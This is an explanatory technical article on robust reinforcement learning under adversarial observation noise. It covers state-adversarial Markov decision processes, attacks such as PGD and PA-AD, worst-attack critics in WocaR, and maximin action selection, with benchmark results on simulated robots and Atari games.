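# Worst-case critics for reinforcement learning with uncertain observations: how they are built and when they are too conservative

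## Acting on observations that may be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. Most methods assume that the agent has accurate information about its situation, which is often false outside a simulator. Position sensors drift, cameras pick up noise, and an attacker may tamper with the readings. One defence is a worst-case critic, a neural network that estimates how much reward the agent would still earn if the errors were as damaging as possible. Training steers the agent towards behaviour for which this estimate is high. However, an agent trained this way can give up a good deal of reward when its observations are correct.

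### Rewards, values and critics

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r, and the environment moves to a new state s' with a probability P(s' | s, a) that depends only on s and a. The agent chooses actions by a rule called its policy, π, which may pick one action per state or assign probabilities to several. The agent tries to maximise the sum of all future rewards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ is usually just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

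Learning methods work with estimates of this sum. The value V(s) is the total the agent can expect from state s onwards under its policy, and Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a in s and follows the policy after that. For the best possible policy the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) max Q*(s', a')

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, the sum runs over next states s' and the maximum over next actions a'. Q-learning uses this equation to update its current estimate Q(s, a) after each observed step, moving it slightly towards the Bellman target, r + γ max Q(s', a'), which combines the reward just received with the algorithm's own estimate of what comes next. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q. Deep Q-networks (DQN) do the same with a neural network in place of a table. One way to build a worst-case critic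 is to put a minimum over possible errors into this target.

Comparing Q across all actions is easy for a game with eighteen joystick moves but awkward for a robot whose action is a list of motor torques. In actor-critic methods, the actor selects actions and the critic estimates their value, as the review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes. The gap between the critic's estimate and its target determines the direction of the actor's update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which appears in many of the experiments below, is an actor-critic method. Once training ends, the actor can run without the critic, so a pessimistic critic changes the behaviour of such an agent only through what the actor learned from it. Q-learning has no separate actor, so the agent chooses every action using the critic's values.

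### An attacker between the environment and the agent

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the usual mathematical model of faulty observations, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary process a perturbation set B(s), the set of observations that may appear in place of the true state s. Each step then runs as follows.

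1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. An attacker picks an observation ŝ from B(s).
3. The agent, which has only ŝ to go on, draws its action from π(· | ŝ).
4. The environment pays the reward for that action in s and moves on from s.

The attacker changes the agent's observations but not the environment. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a car plans its route from a GPS reading. An error in the reading does not move the car, but a route that would be safe from the reported position can run into a wall from the real one. The term "attacker" covers both a person who tampers with the signal and the worst sensor error that the designer wants to guard against.

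In most experiments the perturbation set is a ball around the true state,

B(s) = { ŝ : ‖s − ŝ‖∞ ≤ ε },

which lets the attacker shift every coordinate of the observation by up to ε, all at once. The radius ε is the attacker's budget. Without some such limit the problem would be trivial, since an attacker free to show anything could make the observations worthless. Zhang and colleagues also assume for their analysis that the attacker's choice depends only on the current state and that its rule does not change over time.

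Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* that the attacker in this model knows the true state, and in the strongest attacks the agent's Q-function too, while the agent has only the altered observation. They let the agent use true states during training, when a simulator can supply them, but not afterwards. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines its worst-case value functions within this framework.

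Small changes to an agent's observations can greatly reduce its score. Zhang and colleagues trained a DQN agent on the Atari game Pong until it scored 21, the maximum, and then let an attacker change each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range. The score fell to −21, the minimum.

### Why an accurate Q-function does not help

This failure can occur without a neural network, as a toy problem in the appendix of the same 2020 paper shows. Better networks therefore can't be the whole cure, even though networks are a plausible cause, since image classifiers also fail on tiny, carefully chosen changes to their input.

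There are three states, arranged in a circle, and two actions, "stay" and "move on". In state 1 the agent earns 1 for moving on and nothing for staying. In states 2 and 3 it earns 1 for staying and nothing for moving on. The best policy is to move on from state 1 and stay in states 2 and 3. With correct observations it earns 1 at every step, so with γ = 0.99 each state is worth 100. If an attacker shows state 2 whenever the agent is in state 1, and state 1 whenever it is in state 2 or 3, the agent stays when it is in state 1 and moves on from the other two. It never earns anything, so under this attack each state is worth 0.

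The failure comes from the small gap between the exact Q-values, which are 100 for the right action and 99 for the wrong one in every state. The gap is small because the Bellman equation assumes that the agent will act correctly from the next step on. An attacker who causes the same mistake at every step breaks this assumption, so the Q-values are accurate only for an agent with correct observations. A policy that flips a coin in every state has a value of 50 with or without the attacker, because it ignores its observations. It is completely immune to the attack, but it gives up half of its clean return, the reward it could have had with correct observations.

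The attacker in this example has a lot of power because it can report any state as any other. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, got a similar result with a more limited attacker. They solved a small gridworld exactly, so that the agent walked straight to its goal, and then let an attacker shift the reported position by one cell. The agent repeatedly walked into a trap. They therefore distinguish between a network that extracts the wrong features from a slightly altered input and a policy that is fragile even without approximation error. Smoothing the network addresses the first weakness, but the second calls for a policy chosen to account for observation errors, and a single policy that is best from every state may not exist.

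### Finding the best attack

Suppose the agent's policy is fixed, as it is once training has finished. From the attacker's side, the agent is then just another part of the environment. The attacker observes s, its "action" is to choose an ŝ in B(s), and its reward is −r, the negative of whatever the agent earns. The next state follows the probabilities

P̂(s' | s, ŝ) = Σ π(a | ŝ) P(s' | s, a),

with the sum running over the agent's actions. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, as Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020, and finding the best attack on a fixed policy is therefore a reinforcement learning problem in its own right. An optimal attacker exists under the usual conditions, and it never needs to randomise. The reward that the agent keeps against it is the policy's worst-attack value, which a worst-attack critic tries to estimate. All of this depends on the policy standing still.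 When the agent retrains, the best attack changes as well, and that is a large part of why defending is harder than attacking.

Planning matters to the attacker for the same reason that it matters to any agent. An attack that spoils each decision separately may cost the agent little, while a patient one can lead it step by step into a trap. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call the former myopic and prove that the common heuristic attacks can miss the strongest one. The attacks that recur in the literature are these:

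- Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a search procedure: it changes the observation in small steps along the gradient of some measure of harm and pulls the result back into the ball whenever it strays outside.
- MinBest is one such measure of harm: it makes the action that the agent would have preferred in the true state look as unattractive as possible.
- Maximal action difference (MAD, or MaxDiff) looks for the observation that changes the agent's action the most, whether or not the new action is a bad one.
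- Robust Sarsa trains a fresh Q-function for the fixed policy, with a penalty that keeps it smooth under small changes of action, and then searches for the observation that triggers the action with the lowest Q.
- SA-RL, the learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, solves the attacker's decision process directly with an algorithm such as PPO and needs no access to the inside of the agent.
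- PA-AD, from Sun and colleagues, learns only which way to push the agent's choice of action and leaves it to an optimiser to find an observation that does so, which requires knowledge of the agent's policy.

Attacks often combine PGD with MinBest, as in the ten-step version that Venkatesh and colleagues use. The benchmark *RoAd-RL* (2026) notes that iterative attacks often outperform single-step ones.

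How robust an agent appears depends heavily on which of these it faces. Sun and colleagues attacked ordinary PPO agents that control simulated robots, with the same budget for every attack on a given robot. The average rewards per episode were:

| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | MaxDiff | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 1410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
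| Walker | 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | 1836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | 1759 | 268 | −872 | −2580 |

Random noise reduces the reward of Ant, a four-legged robot, by about 7%, while Robust Sarsa removes nearly all of it. The learned attackers, SA-RL and PA-AD, push the total below zero. Zhang and colleagues observed that theirs, SA-RL, could trick an agent into moving in the opposite direction from its goal. SA-RL does more harm than PA-AD on HalfCheetah but does badly on Atari, where its attacker has to learn to produce an entire image. In the game Boxing, it lowered a DQN agent's score only from 96 to 94, while PA-AD lowered it to 19.

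Any attack that researchers run therefore gives only an upper bound on the worst-attack value, because a stronger attack may always be found. This has happened with agents that looked safe. SA-PPO, a version of PPO trained to keep its actions similar across the perturbation set, still scored 2511 on Ant under the SA-RL attack, but −1296 under PA-AD with the same budget.

### Other kinds of pessimism

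Several other lines of research also use words like "robust", "pessimistic" and "conservative", and some even put a minimum into the critic's target, but they guard against different things.

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows its exact state, but the transition probabilities may differ from those it trained on, for instance because a replacement robot arm does not quite match the old one. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, train a critic on the reward plus the lowest discounted next-state value across a set of transition models. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the set holds three pole lengths. This critic closely resembles a worst-case critic for uncertain observations, except that the agent still chooses its action based on the true state. The term "robust reinforcement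 learning" often refers only to robustness against uncertain transitions. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats both problems in one framework, in which an attacker may act on any component from the observations to the transitions.

Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning is a response to missing data. The agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything out, so most algorithms penalise actions that the record does not contain. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the drawback with a choice between two slot-machine arms. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. If the penalty on uncertainty is large enough, the agent always pulls that arm, even if the second is far better. More varied data would resolve this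 uncertainty but would not make a faulty sensor accurate.

Taking the minimum of two critics corrects a statistical bias. Q-learning takes a maximum over noisy estimates, which tends to select one that is too high. Many actor-critic algorithms therefore train two critics and use the lower value in the target, a method that Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger popularised in 2018. Both critics evaluate the same state and action, so this minimum does not model an attacker. An algorithm can combine it with a worst-case critic, but the two can interfere. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Chang, 2026) reports that adversarial perturbations widen the disagreement between paired critics and bias the targets computed from them.

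Partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) are the closest model to this problem because the agent also never sees the true state. In a POMDP, each observation has a fixed probability given the true state, so the agent can weigh the possible states by how likely they are. The agent has no such probabilities when an attacker adapts to its policy. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021 that once the attacker's rule is fixed, the agent faces a POMDP. When they gave their gridworld, with its attacker held fixed, to a POMDP solver, it returned a policy with eight internal memory states that earned close to the full reward. Past observations and actions can rule out many of the positions that a single observation leaves open. The remaining positions form the belief set. A cautious agent can limit its worst case to this set by using the maximin rule, which chooses the action whose lowest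 value over the set is highest.

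## The worst-attack value of a policy

A policy trained to act similarly on similar observations can still be unsafe. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that can walk home by two routes. Both work when its observations are correct, but one passes so close to a bomb that a slightly wrong step is fatal. A smoothness penalty makes wrong steps smaller but doesn't encourage the agent to take the other route. The paper's method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), does encourage this. It trains an extra network, a worst-attack critic, to estimate the current policy's worst-attack value without training an attacker.

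### From false observations to reachable actions

The attacker chooses an observation, but the environment responds only to the agent's action. Two false observations that lead to the same action do the same harm, so the critic can ignore the observations and consider only the actions they trigger. For a policy π that picks one action per observation, the set of reachable actions in state s is

A_adv(s, π) = { a : π(ŝ) = a for some ŝ in B(s) }.

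In an Atari game, this reduces the attacker's options from an enormous number of altered images to at most eighteen joystick moves. These moves always include the action the agent would take with a correct observation, because the attacker can leave the observation unchanged.

The worst-attack Bellman operator, T, turns any estimate Q into a new one by looking one step ahead:

(TQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) min Q(s', a')

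The operator takes the minimum over the actions a' in A_adv(s', π), where Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions. It treats the first action a as given, so the attack begins in the next state. The value of being in s when the attack has already begun is the minimum of Q(s, a) over the actions a in A_adv(s, π).

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the three actions available in the next state have values of 10, 7 and −20. For simplicity, both the ordinary critic and the worst-attack critic assign these values.

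- The ordinary target uses the best action: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.
- If an attacker can trigger only the first two actions, the worst-attack target is 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3.
- If the attacker can trigger the third as well, the target is 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17.

Adding one action to the set lowers the target by 24.3, even though the reward and the three values are unchanged. The critic therefore depends heavily on the set being correct.

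### Convergence for a fixed policy

If the policy does not change, applying T over and over leads to a single answer from any starting estimate. The proof needs one fact about minima. If two functions f and g on the same set never differ by more than d, their minima don't either. To see this, let a* be the point at which g is lowest. Then

min f ≤ f(a*) ≤ g(a*) + d = min g + d,

and exchanging f and g gives the bound in the other direction. Now take two estimates Q₁ and Q₂ whose largest difference over all states and actions is d. The rewards cancel, which leaves

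|(TQ₁)(s, a) − (TQ₂)(s, a)| ≤ γ Σ P(s' | s, a) |min Q₁(s', a') − min Q₂(s', a')| ≤ γd.

Each application of T multiplies the largest difference between two estimates by at most γ, so T is a contraction. With γ = 0.9, twenty-two applications reduce the difference to about a tenth or less. Repeatedly applying T therefore makes every estimate converge to the one function that T leaves unchanged, the solution of Q = TQ. This function is the worst-attack value because the equation describes the strongest attacker, which triggers the reachable action with the lowest worst-attack value at every step.

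The argument fails while the policy is still changing, because the two minima must be taken over the same set. During training, each update of the actor can add actions to A_adv or remove them. In the example above, an update that makes the third action reachable changes the target from 7.3 to −17, even though the critic's values stay the same. In Q-learning the policy comes directly from the Q-values, so a tiny change in them can be enough to change A_adv. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the critic would find the right value if the policy stopped changing.

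It also doesn't guarantee that the actor improves by following the critic. In ordinary reinforcement learning, learning a better action for state s changes only what the agent does in s. Under attack, the agent also takes that action whenever the attacker disguises another state as s, and the action may be wrong for that state. Liang and colleagues test the full training loop in experiments but don't prove that it converges.

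### Bounding what the network can do

Finding A_adv exactly would mean checking every observation in the ball. WocaR instead computes bounds on the policy network's outputs. The method that needs the least compute is interval bound propagation, which replaces each input with an interval and passes the intervals through the network one layer at a time. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output is at least 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 and at most 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8, and the next layer receives this interval.

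These limits are safe but can be loose, because they ignore how the units' outputs vary together. If two units both output x and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0. But if x is between 0.9 and 1.1, interval arithmetic allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2, and this slack can build up over many layers. For continuous actions, Liang and colleagues describe using a tighter variant that adds a backward pass through the network.

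When the actions are discrete, the method bounds the score that the network gives to each one. An action counts as reachable if its upper limit exceeds the lower limit of every other action. Suppose the first action scores between 5 and 9, the second between 4 and 6, and the third between 1 and 3. The second counts as reachable because its upper limit of 6 exceeds the first's lower limit of 5, but the third does not. If looser bounds put the third action between −1 and 5.5, it also counts as reachable, and if its value is −20, the target in the earlier example falls from 7.3 to −17. For continuous actions, such as motor torques, the method bounds each torque separately and treats every combination within those bounds as reachable, which may include combinations that no single observation would produce.

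Either way, the computed set contains every action that an attacker can trigger and possibly some that it can't. The minimum over a larger set can't be higher, so solving the equation with this set gives a lower bound on the worst-attack value. The policy's value under any actual attack gives an upper bound. A trained critic only approximates the solution, so its output isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound.

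It is also not entirely clear how Liang and colleagues obtained the bounds in their robot experiments. One passage of their appendix describes interval-based bounds, while another describes using the search procedure PGD. PGD finds only the observations its search reaches, so a set built that way could miss reachable actions, which would make the critic too optimistic.

### One round of training

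WocaR is an addition to an existing algorithm. The actor minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L_RL + κ_wst L_wst + κ_reg L_reg

L_RL is the loss of the original algorithm. L_wst is the negative of the average worst-attack value of the actions the policy chooses, so reducing it pushes the actor towards actions that turn out well even under attack. L_reg penalises the policy for changing its action within the perturbation set. The designer sets the two weights, κ_wst and κ_reg. With PPO as the base algorithm, a round of training runs as follows.

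1. The agent acts in the environment with its current policy and stores each transition (s, a, r, s').
2. The ordinary value network learns from the rewards that followed, and the algorithm calculates the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it turned out than expected.
3. For each next state s', the algorithm bounds the actions that the policy could take if an attacker altered the observation. The budget starts small and grows over the course of training.
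4. Fifty steps of gradient descent look for the action in this box with the lowest worst-attack value, â.
5. The worst-attack critic moves towards the target r + γ Q_wst(s', â), or just r if the episode has ended.
6. The algorithm searches the ball around s for the observation that changes the policy's choice of action the most, and multiplies the size of that change by an importance weight w(s).
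7. The actor makes actions more likely if the sum of their advantage and κ_wst Q_wst(s, a) is high, within PPO's usual limit on the size of an update. It also reduces the weighted change from step 6.

The critic learns from transitions the agent has collected anyway. In principle these can be old, because the attack affects the target only through the bounds on the current policy.

The importance weight is the difference in value between the best and worst actions, w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a). In Pong, it is large when the ball is near the agent's paddle and small when all moves work about equally well. PPO has no ordinary Q-network, so Liang and colleagues use V(s) − min Q_wst(s, a) instead.

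The worst-attack term trains the agent to avoid places where a mistake would do serious harm, such as the path beside the bomb. The smoothness term complements it by making mistakes harder to trigger, which shrinks A_adv and brings the worst-attack value closer to the clean value.

### The version for Q-learning

A DQN agent has no separate actor, so WocaR-DQN trains three Q-networks. One is an ordinary Q-network and one is the worst-attack critic. The agent takes its actions from the third, the robust network, and the algorithm therefore computes the reachable actions from the bounds of this network. The robust network learns from a blend of the other two. In the pseudocode, its target is

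r + γ max [ κ_wst Q(s', a') + (1 − κ_wst) Q_wst(s', a') ],

with the maximum over a'. This contradicts the main text, in which Liang and colleagues write that a higher κ_wst makes the policy pay more attention to its worst-attack value. In the formula κ_wst multiplies the ordinary critic, so raising it would have the opposite effect.

The training schedule suggests that the formula has the weights the wrong way round. Liang and colleagues keep κ_wst at 0 for the first 2 million steps and then raise it to 0.5 over the next 4 million. If they followed the formula as printed, the robust network spent the first third of its training on worst-attack values alone and only then began to use ordinary values. With the weights exchanged, it would start as normal Q-learning and slowly become more cautious, which is how they train the PPO version. The same formula appears in an earlier workshop version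 of the paper and in *Towards Robust and Adaptable Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, the dissertation of a co-author, Sun (2023). It is unclear from these texts which weighting they used, but both end with a weight of 0.5 on each critic.

### Training an attacker alongside the agent

The main alternative in 2022 was to train a real attacker. In alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, an SA-RL attacker learns to exploit the current agent, then the agent learns while this attacker alters its observations, and the cycle repeats. PA-ATLA, from Sun and colleagues' 2021 paper, does the same with the PA-AD attacker.

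Alternating training needs more data than using bounds, because the attacker has to be trained against each new version of the policy. A poorly trained attacker misses the strongest attack, which tends to make the agent look safer than it is, while loose bounds tend to make it look more vulnerable. Because a trained attacker can only carry out attacks that are possible, alternating training never prepares the agent for actions that the bounds allow but no real attack could cause.

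An agent may also overfit to the attacker it trained with. In the simulated Walker task, the PA-ATLA agent learned to hop on one leg, which Liang and colleagues took as a possible sign of overfitting. Their own agent, WocaR, learned to lower its body. A strange gait is weak evidence, but the scores on Hopper also suggest overfitting. The PA-ATLA agent earned a reward of 2521 under PA-AD, the kind of attack it had trained against, but only 1529 under SA-RL. The WocaR agent earned 2579 under PA-AD and 2390 under SA-RL.

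### Clean and attacked returns

Liang and colleagues tested WocaR-PPO on the four robots and budgets from the table of attacks in the previous section. The table below gives each method's clean return, then its reward under the PA-AD attack. SA-PPO relies on smoothness alone, and RADIAL trains with a loss built from network bounds.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
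| Plain PPO | 7117 / −356 | 3167 / 160 | 4472 / 804 | 5687 / −2580 |
| SA-PPO | 3632 / 2512 | 3705 / 856 | 4487 / 1042 | 4292 / −1296 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4724 / 2674 | 3740 / 1439 | 5251 / 1395 | 5076 / 1544 |
| ATLA-PPO | 6157 / 2576 | 3291 / 1232 | 3842 / 1224 | 5359 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 6289 / 3840 | 3449 / 2521 | 4178 / 2248 | 5469 / 2986 |
| WocaR-PPO | 6032 / 4269 | 3616 / 2579 | 4156 / 2722 | 5596 / 3164 |

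WocaR has the highest reward under PA-AD on every robot. Its clean return is 15% lower than plain PPO's on HalfCheetah, about 7% lower on Walker and less than 2% lower on Ant. On Hopper it is higher, though plain PPO is erratic on that task. SA-PPO loses about half of the clean return on HalfCheetah and still does worse than WocaR under attack, so a larger clean loss does not necessarily bring better protection.

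The clean loss on HalfCheetah also disappears if the observations are noisy enough. With random noise of the same maximum size, WocaR gets a return of 5969 and plain PPO 5486, and WocaR is ahead on the other three robots too. However, the WocaR agents still lose between 29% and 43% of their clean return under PA-AD, and they are not the best against every attack. Under the maximal action difference attack, PA-ATLA is slightly ahead on HalfCheetah and Ant, and RADIAL is ahead on Walker.

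For the DQN version, the corresponding results on four Atari games, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3/255 of its range, were:

| Training method | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 21.0 / −19.0 | 34.0 / 4.7 | 1308 / 102 | 45,527 / 203 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 / 18.7 | 30.0 / 9.5 | 1245 / 489 | 44,638 / 5516 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 / 13.2 | 33.1 / 10.8 | 1178 / 508 | 44,675 / 1290 |
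| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 / 19.7 | 31.2 / 12.3 | 1220 / 754 | 44,156 / 8239 |

In BankHeist, WocaR's clean return is 7% lower, but it scores 754 under attack instead of 102. In RoadRunner, the result depends heavily on the attack budget. With pixel changes of up to 1/255, the WocaR agent still scores 38,954 under PA-AD, barely more than SA-DQN's 38,432. At 3/255 it loses over 80% of its clean return, although it remains well ahead of the others. WocaR also does poorly on a continuous gridworld, which the next section covers.

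ATLA and PA-ATLA have no DQN versions because of the computation required, so Liang and colleagues compared WocaR with PA-ATLA in BankHeist using A2C, another actor-critic algorithm. At the larger attack budget, PA-ATLA had a return of 1076 without an attack and 757 under PA-AD. The corresponding returns were 1089 and 879 for WocaR, and 1228 and 314 for plain A2C.

Reinforcement learning results vary widely between runs, so for each training method they trained 30 agents and reported one with middling performance. This guards against presenting a lucky run, but it gives little information about how often training goes badly. For the learned attacks on the robots, they trained 100 attackers and reported the agent's lowest reward under any of them, which makes the attacked figures more credible than a single attempt would. They ran the ATLA and PA-ATLA training themselves, so the numbers in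 those rows are not taken from the original papers.

### Training cost

WocaR needed 2 million steps and 2.3 hours to train a Hopper agent, compared with 5 million steps and 5.2 hours for PA-ATLA on the same type of graphics card. For Ant, WocaR needed 7.5 million steps and 8.7 hours, compared with 10 million steps and 12.3 hours for PA-ATLA. The search for the worst action in the box took 18% of the training time.

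WocaR's advantage grows when every method gets only as many training steps as WocaR. On Ant, PA-ATLA's reward under PA-AD then falls from 2986 to 1765, compared with 3164 for WocaR. None of the DQN methods trains an attacker, so WocaR has less training time to save there. WocaR-DQN took about 18 hours, compared with 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 35 for SA-DQN. WocaR's efficiency advantage therefore comes mainly from doing without a learned attacker.

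### Which parts matter, and how much caution to ask for

Liang and colleagues removed WocaR's parts one at a time to see what each contributes. Without the smoothness term, WocaR does worse under attack but still beats the ATLA methods on Hopper, even though those include a smoothness penalty. The researchers conclude that the worst-attack term makes the decisive contribution. Without the importance weight, WocaR also loses some robustness, especially under the learned attacks. Adding the weight to SA-PPO improves that method too. So part of WocaR's lead over SA-PPO may come from smoothing the policy more in important states, though in the PPO version the weight relies on the worst-attack critic.

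They also compared the critic's estimates with the reward that agents actually earned under the strongest attacks. On Walker and Ant, the two rose together during training, which supports using the critic to tell a better policy from a worse one. But the two are on different scales because the algorithm normalises rewards while it learns, so the comparison can't show how far the estimates lie below the true worst-attack value. We still don't know whether loose bounds make the critic much too pessimistic.

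The designer can adjust the trade-off with the weight κ_wst. Liang and colleagues trained agents on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah with 40 values of κ_wst between 0 and 1. As the weight rises, the agents' return increases under attack and decreases with correct observations. Near 0, the result resembles ordinary training, with a high clean return and a very low return under attack. For the main results, they raised the weight gradually from 0 to 0.8 on these three robots and to 0.5 on Ant. The clean losses in the table therefore depend on the chosen weight as well as the method, and a designer who expects weaker or rarer attacks could choose a lower weight.

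### Later uses in constrained control and radio

The operator also works for safety limits. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives a cost for unsafe behaviour alongside its reward and must keep the total cost below a threshold. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, estimate the highest cost that an attacker could cause by replacing the minimum over reachable actions with a maximum:

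(TQ_c)(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) max Q_c(s', a')

The printed training target, however, takes a minimum where the paper's own definition takes a maximum, so the critic would learn the lowest cost an attacker could cause. The minimum is probably a misprint.

They tested the method on simulated balls and cars that had to stay out of hazardous areas, using an attack whose strength can build up over time. In the task where a ball had to move around a circle, the cost under this attack was 75.4 for an undefended agent, 25.3 for an agent trained against a cost-maximising attacker, and 3.8 for TCRL. Removing the worst-case cost constraint raised TCRL's cost to 17.5 and left the reward almost unchanged, so the constraint contributes to safety. Against the cost-maximising attacker, however, the agent trained against it was safer than TCRL on all four tasks.

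Some of TCRL's caution looks unnecessary. When driving a car along a bounded track, the undefended agent already had zero cost with correct observations, yet the TCRL agent earned 7% less reward. On all four tasks, the TCRL agents earned more reward under the strongest attack than without it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the agents acting defensively when they are not attacked. The result also suggests that the attack is far from the worst case for reward, since it was meant to lower reward as well as raise cost.

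Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty*, consider a radio receiver that measures jamming with a limited error and chooses a channel, a transmission power and a type of modulation. Their worst-case operator takes the minimum over false observations rather than over actions, so it also covers policies that randomise. They prove that it converges for a fixed policy. Both of their algorithms keep the ordinary Q-learning target and add a penalty, so neither trains a critic with this operator. One algorithm uses PGD to find the observation that most favours a wrong action, and penalises the network if that action has the highest estimated value there. The other uses interval bounds to penalise every action whose upper bound exceeds the lower bound of the best action.

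If the interval penalty reaches zero in a state, an attack there can trigger only the best action, so it does no harm. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, the interval version remained completely stable within the assumed error, while the PGD version fluctuated slightly. Their task favours this approach because they set γ to 0.3. A reward three steps ahead then counts for less than 3% of an immediate one, so planning around future attacks would gain little. The approach also has a limit that better training cannot remove. If the observations vary continuously, an agent that acts differently in different places must switch between actions somewhere, and an attacker can trigger either action near the switch. A worst-attack critic can teach the agent to switch where the wrong action does little harm.

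## Choosing for the worst possible true state

A worst-attack critic helps to train a policy that still takes each observation at face value. An agent can also allow for errors at the moment it acts. If the observation ŝ lies within ε of the true state, then the true state lies within ε of ŝ. The agent can therefore consider every state it might be in and choose the action whose worst outcome among them is best. This is the maximin rule:

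π(ŝ) = arg max min Q(s̄, a)

The minimum is over the candidate states s̄ in B(ŝ), the maximum is over the actions a, and "arg max" means the action that attains the maximum.

Suppose an observation is compatible with three states, and the agent can go left, go right or wait. The Q-values are:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Lowest of all three | Lowest without state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
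| Left | 10 | 9 | −50 | −50 | 9 |
| Right | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary agent that observes state 1 goes left, because left has the highest value there. The maximin agent goes right, which is worth at least 2 in every candidate state. Going right is worth 8 less than going left if the agent really is in state 1, and 52 more if it is in state 3. The rule ignores how likely each state is, so the agent goes right even if state 3 is very improbable. Venkatesh and colleagues defend this by arguing that an average would mix the bad candidate with harmless ones, while an attacker can pick the bad one.

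If the agent can tell from earlier observations that it is not in state 3, the lowest value of left rises from −50 to 9, and the maximin rule picks left again. The agent's caution therefore depends on how many states it can rule out.

### A certified rule for a trained network

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added the maximin rule to a DQN agent that had already finished training. The network stays as it is, and only the choice of action changes. Finding the exact minimum of a neural network over a ball takes too long for a robot that must act in real time, so they use a lower bound. Like the interval bounds in WocaR, it is safe but can be loose. For each action, they replace the network within the ball by a linear function A·s + c that never exceeds it. The lowest value of this function has a simple formula:

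A·ŝ + c − Σ εᵢ |Aᵢ|

The sum runs over the inputs, and the agent takes the action with the highest result. Each input i has its own budget εᵢ, because a robot's inputs may include positions, speeds and torques with very different errors. An input the agent knows exactly gets a budget of 0 and doesn't make the agent more cautious.

Lütjens and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation where a vehicle has to reach its goal without hitting another moving agent, whose position it observes with errors. As the assumed budget for these errors increased, the vehicle kept a greater distance and had fewer collisions. Its reward rose until the budget reached about 0.1 metres, then fell sharply because the vehicle ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. They think the larger balls of candidate states contained states unlike any in the training data, for which the Q-values were inaccurate.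 They add that even with perfect Q-values, the vehicle could stop or flee if every action might lead to a collision from some candidate state.

The best budget can also be much smaller than the largest possible error. In a pole-balancing task, adding random noise of up to 0.25 to every observation reduced the ordinary agent's reward from 199 to 141. The maximin agent, with an assumed budget of 0.05, recovered to 180. Random noise rarely takes its most harmful value, so guarding against the full range may lose more reward than it protects.

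*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), a longer version of this work, sets out what the rule guarantees. If one action is worth at most q in some candidate state and another is worth more than q in all of them, the exact maximin rule never picks the first. This can fail when the rule uses lower bounds, since a loose bound may make the better action look worse. Loose bounds seem to have mattered little in the paper's collision task, where a tighter but slower bound led to the same action more than 99% of the time for budgets below 0.1.

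The agent can also calculate an upper limit on how much it loses by being cautious. It takes the highest upper bound of any action and subtracts the lower bound of the action it chose. In the example above, the limit for going right is 10 − 2 = 8, which is exactly what the agent loses if it is in state 1.

For Pong, Everett and colleagues could compute the minimum exactly. Their attacker shifted the image of the ball down by a whole number of pixels, up to seven, so the agent only had to check a few positions. The reward was highest when the largest shift the agent allowed for roughly matched the attacker's limit, and it fell when the agent allowed for more. An agent can therefore be too cautious even when its bounds are exact.

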